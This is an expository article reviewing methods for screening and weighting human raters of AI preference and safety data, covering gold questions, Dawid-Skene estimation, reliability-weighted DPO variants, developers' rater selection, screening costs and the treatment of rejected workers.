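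For the last two roles, Coyne advises against using any gold labels. That seems too broad if it includes simple attention checks. Members of a panel that represents the public still need to read the prompt, and a garbled answer or a trap question can check this without testing their opinions, unlike a borderline case of political bias. How to treat inconsistent answers to repeated items also depends on the role. An inconsistent judgment deserves less weight when raters are supplying evidence, but when they are acting as voters, changing their minds shouldn't reduce the weight of their votes.

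DICES shows how much the choice of role can matter. Its expert labels, which came from the people who write the company's guidelines for raters, differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts chose "unsafe" in 30% of conversations, and only the crowd majority did in 4%. If an organiser drew gold questions at random from this set and used the expert labels as answers, a rater who always sided with the majority would fail about a third of them, more than twice the 15% limit borrowed from the ITU. That rater may need training if the job is to apply company policy, but if the job is to represent users, the expert labels are the wrong answer key.

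### Checking whether scores follow severity

An organiser can also test whether a rater's scores rise as the content gets worse, however strict the rater is. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures for this. The first checks whether items with higher scores are more likely to be real violations. The second is roughly the chance that a violation gets a higher score than an acceptable item.

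Suppose raters score four acceptable outputs and four violations on a scale from 0 to 4. A strict rater gives the acceptable outputs 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the violations 3, 4, 4 and 4. The violation has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairings. A lenient rater who scores every output two points lower also gets 14 out of 16, while a rater who gives every output a 4 gets zero. Uniform strictness therefore doesn't improve a rater's result on the second measure, unlike on the ratio based on themes.

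To use these measures, the organiser needs to know which outputs are violations. Mishra and colleagues determine this either from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. Someone with a coherent minority view may score badly against both. Repeat items could help to explain a bad score, because a rater who disagrees with the reference but answers repeat items consistently probably has a different standard, while one who also answers inconsistently is more likely to be careless or undecided. The organiser could then interview the consistent rater, as the ITU suggests for odd scores, and exclude or retrain the inconsistent one.

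### When the question produces the wrong label

Some faults in safety data would remain even if every rater were careful and agreed with the developer. PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the gold questions in the Prolific experiment, records which of two answers is safer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check these answers against a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The model classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe.

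The raters may have correctly chosen the safer answer. If one answer gives a detailed plan for smuggling weapons and the other gives a vague one, the vague plan is safer but still harmful. A developer who treats the preferred answer as an example of safe behaviour will train the model to give vague smuggling advice.

The same researchers found the opposite problem in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. In it, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because "rejected" often meant that an answer was less helpful. Both percentages depend on the AI judge and how strict its policy is. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the judge labeled the preferred answer safe and the other unsafe.

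No rule for excluding raters could repair these labels, since a perfect rater would have produced them too. Gold questions in the same format wouldn't reveal the fault either. The organiser has to ask a different question, for example by having raters judge each answer separately or by adding the option "both are unsafe". Adding a clear refusal as a hidden reference could also help, because comparing it with the vague smuggling plan would show that the plan was only the better of two bad answers.

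### What anchors tied to a written policy could fix

A written policy gives raters the same question to answer, and raters who use one can agree closely. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three people used the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, to label model responses to nine kinds of attack. Their kappa was 0.786, close to the agreement that Van Doren and Ford reported and far above that in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The gap can't all be attributed to the policy, because the materials, instructions and raters also differed.

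The correct label also changes when the policy does. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company whose model refuses all critical medical questions. The company then decides to allow general wellness explanations but still forbid diagnoses with prescriptions. The same answer explaining how poor sleep can cause headaches might break the first policy and comply with the second.

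Under the new policy, the headache explanation could serve as a clearly acceptable anchor, and a diagnosis that names a drug and dose could serve as a clearly violating one. An answer that lists possible causes of the user's symptoms without choosing one would be a good boundary item if the policy's writers have decided how to treat it.

The answer key has to change on the same day as the policy. Suppose three of 20 control items concern medical advice that the new policy allows, but the key still marks them as violations. If the organiser allows the usual three failures, about 53% of careful raters who err on 5% of items would be excluded, compared with 1.6% under a correct key. The remaining raters would include some who had never read the new policy.

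Anchors with agreed scores might also reduce the 13-point gap between strict and lenient raters in PluriHarms, where the labelled examples covered only 0 and 100. A third example at 50 would show everyone where "harmful" begins. Nobody appears to have tested this on safety labels, and it would reduce only the part of the gap that comes from raters using the scale differently. If they disagree about whether a question about the self-harm literature should be answered, the organiser has to choose a position before writing the anchor. Raters who match it are following the organiser's policy, so their scores no longer show what they would have decided themselves.

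## Experiments that weight raters when training a model

An organiser can weight each rater's judgments by reliability instead of excluding unreliable raters. The ITU does this for numerical scores, but labels such as "harmful" or "A is better" need a different formula.

### What one good rater is worth

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time calls an output harmful, and three raters who are each right 60% of the time call it safe. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that harmful and safe outputs are equally common. The probability of these four votes is 0.9 × 0.4³, or 0.0576, if the output is harmful, and 0.1 × 0.6³, or 0.0216, if it is safe. The output is therefore 2.67 times as likely to be harmful as safe, so the probability that it is harmful is 73%.

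Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a vote. A rater with accuracy p adds this weight to the side they choose:

w = log(p / (1 − p))

The 90% rater gets a weight of 2.20 and each 60% rater gets 0.41. The three 60% raters total only 1.22, and it would take six to outvote the better rater. With a plain vote and ties settled by coin toss, this panel of four is right only 76% of the time, which is worse than its best member alone. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts for the other side.

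Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions, and regard independence as the only truly restrictive one. If the three weaker raters always make the same mistakes, their votes contain no more information than one vote and should together add 0.41, not 1.22.

The formula also needs each rater's true accuracy, which the organiser can only estimate. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all of 20 control items right, and the formula would then give them an infinite weight. When there are few control items, Berend and Kontorovich consider using the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight. This can't exceed 0.5, but it makes less use of a single outstanding rater. Another remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary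 wrong answer to each rater's record, which gives a rater with 20 out of 20 a weight of log(21), or 3.04.

In the Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues, raters who passed the gold questions would get a weight of 2.47 based on their accuracy on the ordinary pairs. Those who failed would get 1.46, so two of them together would outvote one rater who passed.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

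*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers, using patient records as an example. The method alternates between estimating the labels from the raters' accuracies and estimating the accuracies from the labels, until the results stop changing. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, such as calling a harmful output safe. The example below uses a single accuracy per rater, as *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) does for panels of language models.

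Five raters label seven outputs as harmful (H) or safe (S):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | H | S | H | S | H | S | S |
| Rater B | H | S | H | S | H | S | S |
| Rater C | S | H | H | S | H | S | H |
| Rater D | H | S | S | H | H | S | H |
| Rater E | H | S | H | S | S | H | H |

The first round goes like this:

1. Take the majority label for each output. The first six are four to one, and output 7 is harmful by three votes to two.
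2. Compare each rater with these labels. A and B match six of seven, and C, D and E match five.
3. Calculate the weights, which are log(6/1), or 1.79, for A and B, and log(5/2), or 0.92, for the others.
4. Count the votes again. On output 7, "safe" now has 3.58 and "harmful" has 2.75, so the output is safe with a probability of 70%.

In the second round, raters get partial credit for uncertain outputs. The estimated accuracy of A and B rises from 86% to 95%, while that of C, D and E falls from 71% to 61%. The estimated probability that output 7 is safe is now 99%, but the procedure is still using the same 35 labels, which are too little evidence to justify that confidence. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* also warns that the procedure may settle on a solution that doesn't fit the data best.

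### When most of the panel makes the same mistake

Now suppose the same five people label ten different outputs. Everyone labels six of them correctly. The remaining four contain instructions involving a chemical that only A and B recognise, so A and B correctly call them harmful and the other three people call them safe.

The majority labels match C, D and E on all ten outputs, and A and B on only six. The estimated accuracies are therefore 100% for the three who missed the danger and 60% for the two who noticed it, when the true figures are the other way round. Further rounds don't help, because the weights now favour the majority even more strongly. Adding raters who don't know the chemical wouldn't help either.

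A few control items can break this circularity. The organiser fixes the labels whose answers are known, and the software estimates the rest. If only one of the four chemical outputs has a known answer, C, D and E still match nine labels and A and B match seven, so the software sides with the majority. With two known answers, all five raters match eight. In the first round, the three-to-two majority still gives the other two chemical outputs an 80% probability of being safe. But A and B now have eight certain matches and a 20% chance of being right on each of the other two, so their estimated accuracy is 84%, while the others' falls to 76%. The probability that these two outputs are safe then drops to 54% in the second round, 17% in the third and below 1% in the fourth.

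Knowing the correct answers for any of the six easy outputs would have changed nothing, so the control items have to cover the subject the panel gets wrong.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used known answers in this way, starting the Dawid-Skene procedure from 400 human labels and applying it to two AI classifiers. Such labels are especially useful when there are only two raters, because a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

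### Weighting the raters of two preference datasets

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid-Skene estimation to preference labels and trained language models on the result. They call the method reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO). The July 2026 study used only the helpfulness ratings from two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, with about four labels per comparison. The other 11,824 comparisons came from HelpSteer2.

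The researchers estimated how often each rater chose A, B or a tie for each of the three possible inferred answers. A rater's reliability is the share of correct choices, averaged across the three cases. The researchers removed comparisons whose inferred answer was a tie, then weighted the rest by how well the raters agreed.

Suppose raters with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 prefer answer A, and one with 0.5 prefers B. A's share of the total reliability is 1.5 / 2.0, or 75%. The method converts this share into an entropy H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and then into a weight:

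s = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

Here H is 0.81 and the weight s is 0.59. A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50. If the three raters had counted equally, the weight would have been 0.54, so their different reliabilities changed it only slightly.

The researchers inserted this weight into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The loss for one comparison is

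loss = −s × log(1 / (1 + exp(−m)))

The margin m measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Ordinary DPO sets s to 1.

Two benchmarks measured the results, AlpacaEval 2 with 805 prompts and Arena-Hard with 500 harder ones. In both, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The first figure in each cell is the AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for answer length, and the second is the Arena-Hard win rate:

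| Dataset and model | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 30.28 / 36.9 | 35.55 / 43.7 | 38.30 / 46.6 |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.12 / 74.4 | 50.82 / 78.2 | 51.95 / 77.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 30.28 / 36.9 | 28.78 / 35.0 | 31.82 / 36.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.12 / 74.4 | 44.34 / 74.8 | 46.42 / 76.9 |

The study also tested two other training methods, SimPO and IPO, and reported AlpacaEval win rates without the length correction. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them significantly. The other four, all with Qwen, decreased by at most 1.1 points.

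Some of the gains only recovered performance lost in training. Ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 left Llama worse than before training, and with RGPO its Arena-Hard score was still slightly below the starting point. The largest gain on Arena-Hard was with SimPO, where RGPO raised Llama's score from 6.1% to 26.1%, but the model had scored 36.9% before any of this training.

### Where the gain came from

Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately, using Llama and MultiPref:

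| Method | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.55 | 39.51 | 43.7 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77 | 38.97 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels only | 37.48 | 40.13 | 45.4 |
| Both | 38.30 | 40.74 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the inferred labels. Used alone, the agreement weights had almost no effect and lowered two of the three results. A stronger version of the weights, which gave evenly split comparisons no influence, reduced the length-corrected win rate to 35.54% even with the inferred labels, no better than ordinary DPO.

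The inferred labels may have helped by removing close comparisons. RGPO labeled 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for a plain average of the ratings, so it left 7,424 comparisons for training instead of 9,177. Using 19% fewer comparisons also shortened each training pass by 19%. Dropping every comparison with a divided vote might have worked just as well, without estimating which raters were reliable.

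The researchers compared RGPO with a simpler filter that removed labels whose raters had marked them "not confident" or "random guess". The filter reached 36.08% on AlpacaEval and 45.2% on Arena-Hard, lower than RGPO on both. But it removed only 4% of the labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using information about the raters from the benefit of discarding more doubtful data.

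Each model was trained once, with a single random seed, but another test gives some idea of the noise. When the researchers varied how sharply the weights responded to agreement, the Arena-Hard results were 44.4%, 46.6%, 44.3%, 46.2%, 45.3% and 45.2%, with no clear trend. All six beat ordinary DPO's 43.7%, so there was probably a real gain, but the reported result, 46.6%, is the best of the six.

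### Raters with few labels and raters without names

Most MultiPref raters had reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, and the average was 0.646. Huang and colleagues found that raters below 0.4 were mainly people who had labelled very few comparisons, so their estimates were unstable. Excluding everyone below 0.4 would mostly remove people for having done little work. The study of Indian-language translation had a similar problem, since most raters who failed its discernment test had dropped out early. It would be safer to pull each estimate towards the panel average until the rater has given enough labels.

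HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each rating's position in the record as a person. They assigned all the first ratings to "rater 0", all the second ratings to "rater 1" and so on. The six positions had reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699 and differed in how generous their scores were. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the positions contain useful information. But the differences could come from how the dataset was assembled, for example if only disputed answers received extra ratings. The HelpSteer2 results therefore don't show that weighting individual people works.

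The benchmarks' use of AI judges also limits the conclusion. If the panel and the judge both favor confident answers, a model trained on labels that agree more closely with the panel will score higher, whether or not its answers are correct.

### Using the model as another rater

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also trained on MultiPref with a separate reliability for each of the 227 raters. They did not compare the raters with one another. During training, their software checks each label against the language model's current preference. If the model gives probability p to the answer the rater chose, and the rater's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

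c = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 20% and the rater's reliability is 0.9, the label still has a 69% chance of being correct. With a reliability of 0.6, that chance falls to 27%, and training mostly pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected. A rater's new reliability is the average of c over their labels.

This is log-odds voting with the model as an extra voter. It works even if each comparison has only one label, but the model's biases affect the result. If the model favours long answers, people who prefer short ones will look less reliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look right.

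On AlpacaEval, the method raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The researchers report similar gains with a different AI judge. These results and RGPO's results on MultiPref are the most relevant findings on weighting, because the labels and disagreements came from real, identifiable people.

The researchers' other training experiments used data without rater identities, so they treated all the labels as coming from one person. The method still improved all 16 results over the ordinary versions of four training methods, but those gains can't come from differences between raters. The gains also depended on the starting reliability. With Mistral and DPO, the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% when the starting reliability was 0.9, but only to about 31% when it was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

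To check the reliability estimates, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's choices as correct and randomly reversed labels for one or two simulated raters. The estimates closely followed the true error rates. Errors that raters share would be a harder test.

### One weight for each comparison

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026) does not use rater identities. Each comparison starts with a weight of 1 and keeps it unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough. A weight of 0.5 makes the comparison uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses it.

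There is a limit to what anyone can learn from a single label. If the true difference between the answers' scores is d, and a reversed label is as likely as a correct one, even a perfect model misjudges whether the label was reversed with probability

error = 1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

For a pair that careful raters agree on 90% of the time, d is 2.20 and the error is 10%. For the two wedding summaries, d is 0.29 and the error is 43%. A rater's record across many comparisons can help distinguish a careless choice from an honest one on a close pair, but this method doesn't use that record.

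Luo and colleagues tested the method on 19,852 comparisons, some of which they had reversed at random. A reward model then judged each trained model against one trained with DPO on unaltered labels. PLC-DPO is an earlier method that also corrects individual comparisons:

| Labels reversed | DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
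| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

RW-DPO, the new method, almost eliminated the damage from random reversals, even though it lowered the weight of only about 30% of the reversed comparisons, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did just as well overall, although its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. Identifying wrong labels therefore can't explain PLC-DPO's success, and may explain only part of RW-DPO's.

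Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct than random ones. In simulations without a language model, Luo and colleagues compared random reversals with reversals that depended on a feature of the answers, as a bias towards length would. RW-DPO reduced DPO's estimation error by 40% when the reversals were random and by 21% when they depended on the feature.

### Reversing the labels of adversarial raters

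A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the organiser knows which is which. A rater could be wrong that often by accident after misreading the direction of a scale, as some listeners did when they compared two clips in the wrong order.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, a project that first appeared in January 2026, give each rater a trust value that can be negative:

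P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−trust × (a − b)))

Here a and b are the reward model's scores for the two options. Training estimates the scores and trust values together. A rater's labels are kept if the trust value is positive, have little effect if it is near zero, and are reversed if it is negative.

All the raters in the study were simulated, and they judged robot movements instead of text. In one sweeping task, three raters were reliable and one always gave the wrong answer. The robot trained with trust values succeeded about 85% of the time, while one trained with equal weights almost never did. A rater who reversed only some labels, at random, had little influence instead of a negative value.

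The equation has a second, mirror-image solution in which every trust value and every score changes sign. The predictions stay the same, but the robot learns to do the opposite of what the reliable raters wanted. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with equal trust and no differences in score, so that the larger group of raters determines the direction. With four raters, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs when three were reliable and one was adversarial, and in none when one was reliable and three were adversarial. Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of outside information to fix the direction for future work. A few gold questions could supply that information, because a reliable rater would get most of them right and an adversarial one would get most of them wrong.

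Reversing a rater's labels is riskier with preference and safety labels than with robot tasks. If most raters think a model should answer a political question and a minority consistently thinks it should refuse, excluding the minority would discard its votes, but reversing its labels would count those votes for the majority. An organiser should therefore reverse labels only when gold questions with defensible answers, or a conversation with the rater, show that the rater misunderstood the task.

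### Estimating users' attention from their choices

Chatbot companies can also collect preferences by showing users two answers to their own question and asking which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that gold questions don't suit this setting, because the company doesn't choose what users ask. They propose generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. A user who pays attention should choose the stronger model's answer more often.

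If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons on average. A user who pays attention to a fifth of the comparisons and guesses on the rest chooses it in about 27. The weaker model works as an anchor, like the deliberately bad chatbot in the experiment by Ji and colleagues, but no single answer has to be wrong.

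Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. The attentive choices came from a reward model, and the careless ones were random. In the main experiments, they trained on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. With one set of prompts, this raised the trained model's win rate over the starting model from 63% to 67% for one mix of users and from 58% to 64% for another. With a second set, it rose from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%.

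The filter works only when there is a noticeable gap between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. With μ at 0.74, the win rate with filtering was 64%.

Real users might be harder to classify. Someone who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6 or mostly guessing with a μ of 1. The main analysis assumes that everyone has the same, known μ. But attentive users would look careless if they found both models equally good because they asked simple questions, or preferred the weaker model because they wanted short answers.

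### The experiment nobody has published

No known published experiment has used hidden controls to screen or weight raters, trained a model on their labels, and compared it with a model trained on all the labels. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of raters who passed gold questions but did not train a model on their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues used a filter that changed some majority safety labels. They propose multiplying each label's training loss by a weight based on the rater's consistency, the item's consistency and the item's sensitivity to wording. They warn that exclusion may discard valid labels along with noise, and recommend exclusion mainly when the problems are confined to identifiable raters or items.

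Developers filter preference data before training, but they often use reward models instead of testing the raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to determine whether to keep or reverse each label, and people agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep and 92% of the decisions to reverse. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that such filtering raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 69.0% to 85.4% with Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% with StackExchange data. Filtering may therefore do little for data that are already good. Filtering with a reward model can also pass on that model's preferences, which hidden controls with independent answers might avoid.

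Existing figures allow a rough guess at the effect of hidden controls. If half of the raters in the Prolific experiment had failed, excluding them would have reduced the share of wrong labels from about 13% to 8%. Judging by the choice-blindness study's simulation, that might raise a small reward model's accuracy by about half a percentage point, minus any loss from training on half as many labels. The gain could be larger if the excluded raters shared a bias.

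A proper test would train one model on all the labels, one on the screened labels, one with the raters weighted by their control results, and one on a random selection of labels as large as the screened set. The last model would show how much of any difference came from having less data. Experts who had not written the control items would then judge the models' outputs, because an AI judge might share the raters' biases.

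## Screening in working annotation programmes, its costs and how raters defeat it

When AI developers disclose how they screen raters, they mostly describe tests that candidates take before the work starts, and say much less about checks hidden among the items afterwards.

### How developers chose their raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired the raters for InstructGPT, their 2022 model, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They also considered how well candidates said they could recognise sensitive speech, so the final choice was subjective and the cutoffs were flexible.

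The researchers also changed their priorities during the project. They told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A control item that compared a helpful but partly false answer with an accurate but less helpful one could have had a different correct answer in each stage.

For its early assistant, Anthropic spot-checked crowd workers' writing rather than filtering workers by the quality of their labels, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers looked for sophisticated, varied conversations with the model, conjecturing that people who write well also judge answers well. They thought data from the general MTurk population was considerably worse, but did not study this systematically. The approach was quick, but good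 writing is now weak evidence about a rater because chatbots can produce it.

Meta's tests were stricter. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. In the second, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers to 42 questions, some on sensitive topics. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. If each question is independent, a candidate who agrees with the team 90% of the time has an 81% chance of passing the third test, and one who agrees 80% of the time has a 23% chance. Testing for agreement is a good way to find people who will apply the team's standards, but it can't reveal a bias that the team shares.

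*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar annotation process with an extra step, in which raters could edit their preferred answer to improve it. Since then, the leading developers have disclosed less. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documentation for GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen and found that developers mostly explain what they ask raters to do, but give few details of how they select and train raters or filter the data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies now use hidden controls.

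### What recent datasets disclose

Papers that accompany public datasets are more informative. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, annotators had to reach a set level of agreement with expert labels before starting live work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and three to five people rated each comparison. The researchers set higher entry requirements for science, code and multilingual tasks than for general ones. They also left comparisons out of reward-model training if even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart.

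*Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 38% of its samples, 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific and 15% because the annotators could not agree. The annotators were a small group of PhD students, so careless clicking was probably not the main cause. Removing disputed items is simpler than deciding which raters to trust, but it also removes honest disagreements and keeps any mistake that all the annotators made.

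Other projects rely on lighter checks. For its human evaluation, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used MTurk workers whose clients had approved at least 95% of their past work, paid them $0.01 per comparison and took the majority verdict of three. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle private information, paid 599 annotators £10 an hour and limited each to six samples. That limit brings in a wide range of people but leaves little room for control items, since adding just one to the six samples would make it a seventh of the work.

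A paper that mentions no screening may still have used it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of annotation reporting from 2018 to 2025, records "no" for filtering both when researchers trusted their experts without checking them and when the paper gave no details.

### Hidden answer keys on a health hotline

One of the fullest first-hand accounts of hidden controls comes from outside chatbot training. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a system at Qure.ai, a health AI company that hired three annotators to process calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. The annotators transcribe each call, translate it into English and extract facts such as the place and the diseases mentioned. Automatic transcripts are only rough drafts because callers often switch between Portuguese and Changana or Makhuwa.

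Khan first considered measuring agreement, but three people who mishear the same muffled word will agree perfectly. The team hid known answers instead. Each batch contains 30 calls, three of which doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have already processed. The annotators don't know which three. Software then scores each task separately:

| Task | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
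| Transcription | 100% minus the character error rate | 85% |
| Translation | COMET, a neural network that compares meaning | 90% |
| Extraction | Exact match for single facts, F1 for lists | 90% |

F1 penalises both omissions and inventions. If precision is the share of listed symptoms that are right, and recall is the share of true symptoms that the annotator listed, then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

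An annotator who finds two of three symptoms and adds a wrong one has precision and recall of two thirds, and so an F1 of 67%.

Separate scores matter because the same mistake can be trivial in one task and serious in another. Khan's example is an annotator who hears "malaria" instead of "measles". In a transcript of 1,000 characters, this error changes at most seven characters and leaves the transcription score above 99%, but the extracted disease is wrong. The system also averages the three scores, which can hide such failures. An annotator who scores 99% and 95% on the other two tasks but 67% on extraction still averages 87%.

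The team built in several protections for annotators. The software freezes a copy of the trusted answer when a call enters a batch, so a doctor's later correction can't change an old score. A higher pass mark applies only to future work. If the translation scorer breaks down, the result is "ungradable" rather than zero. Annotators can also answer "I'm unsure", because they might otherwise invent something.

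For the other 27 calls, a reviewer either accepts the work or returns it with comments so the annotator can fix it. Returning work takes more staff time than deleting it, but the annotator learns from the mistake.

Khan calls the pass marks "educated guesses" and gives no figures on whether the annotators improved. A doctor might also mishear the same muffled word as an annotator, which would make the key wrong too. Collecting scores is also slow. Each batch has three gold calls and an annotator can claim at most two batches a day, so 20 scores take at least four days.

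### What a usable rating costs

The hotline gives 10% of each batch to control items. Organisers pay for these, and usually also for work that they later discard. If controls take up a share c of the items and the organiser discards a share d of the remaining ratings, each usable rating costs

price per rating × 1 / ((1 − c) × (1 − d))

Suppose an organiser buys 1,000 ratings at $1 each, uses 5% of them as controls, and discards 10% of the rest. That leaves 855 usable ratings, which cost $1.17 each. With 20% controls and 80% of the rest discarded, only 160 remain, and each costs $6.25. The second case is realistic, since about four in five raters failed the filter in the 2025 translation study by Ul Haq and colleagues.

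The organiser could instead skip the controls and buy more ratings. Imagine a test of whether a new model is better than an old one, in which careful raters choose the new model 60% of the time. If 20% of the raters flip coins, the expected result falls to 58%, and the lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to eight. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so detecting the smaller lead as reliably takes (10/8)², or 1.56, times as many. In general, if a share f of the raters flip coins, the number of ratings to buy, relative to a panel of careful raters with no controls, is

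without screening: 1 / (1 − f)²

with perfect screening: 1 / ((1 − c) × (1 − f))

| Raters who flip coins | No screening | Perfect screening, 5% controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 2.11 |

Under these assumptions, screening saves money when the share of coin-flippers is larger than the share of control items. It saves about 16% of the budget with 20% coin-flippers and nearly half with 50%.

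The comparison assumes that every rating costs the same, that all raters label equally many items, and that the organiser pays everyone. It treats bad raters as a separate group who guess on every item, an extreme case of the model used by Liu and colleagues. If every rater instead guesses on a fifth of the items, the test still needs 1.56 times as many ratings, and excluding people doesn't help.

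Real screening also misclassifies some raters. If 20% of raters answer at random, an organiser using the six-item test described earlier, which wrongly excludes 26.5% of careful raters, would need about 1.80 times as many ratings, more than with no screening. With the 20-item test and its limit of three failures, the organiser would need about 1.34 times as many. But keeping 20 controls to 5% of the work means giving each rater 400 items, which is impractical for something like *PrivacyAlign*, where each rater gets six.

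Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share, such as a preference for the new model's longer answers. Controls help only if they test for that bias.

Paying more for better raters is another option. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 survey respondents from ten platforms. Panels that recruit their own members charged more than marketplaces that resell access to other panels, but they cost the least per response of acceptable quality. Some of the researchers have ties to Prolific, which runs such a panel and funded the study.

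### Who pays for a failed check

An organiser who refuses to pay for rejected work lowers the cost in the formula by passing it to the raters. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, describes crowdwork platforms where raters are paid for a task only if the client approves it. Microsoft's human rights assessment of its AI supply chain listed unpaid labour among the risks.

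Even a good test will reject some careful raters. Under the 20-item rule, a careful rater fails 1.6% of the time. In a programme with 6,400 careful raters, about 100 would fail, or about 400 if one of the 20 answers in the key were wrong. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays a Business Insider report on Scale AI's internal spreadsheets, which labelled some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

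Researchers also reject work on weaker evidence than a failed gold question. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen workers use AI. The signs they relied on most were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. A worker who writes formally could lose a day's pay this way without anyone discovering the mistake.

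A rejection can also make a rater ineligible for future work. Someone with 100 approved tasks and three rejected ones has an approval rate of 97.1%, too low for any client who requires 98%.

Organisers can decide whether to use a rating separately from whether to pay for it, as Graham and colleagues did in their translation experiments. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid all their survey participants, including those they suspected of using AI. At the hotline, reviewers send flawed work back. Paying everyone rewards some careless people, but an organiser can limit the loss by giving newcomers a short paid trial before a large batch.

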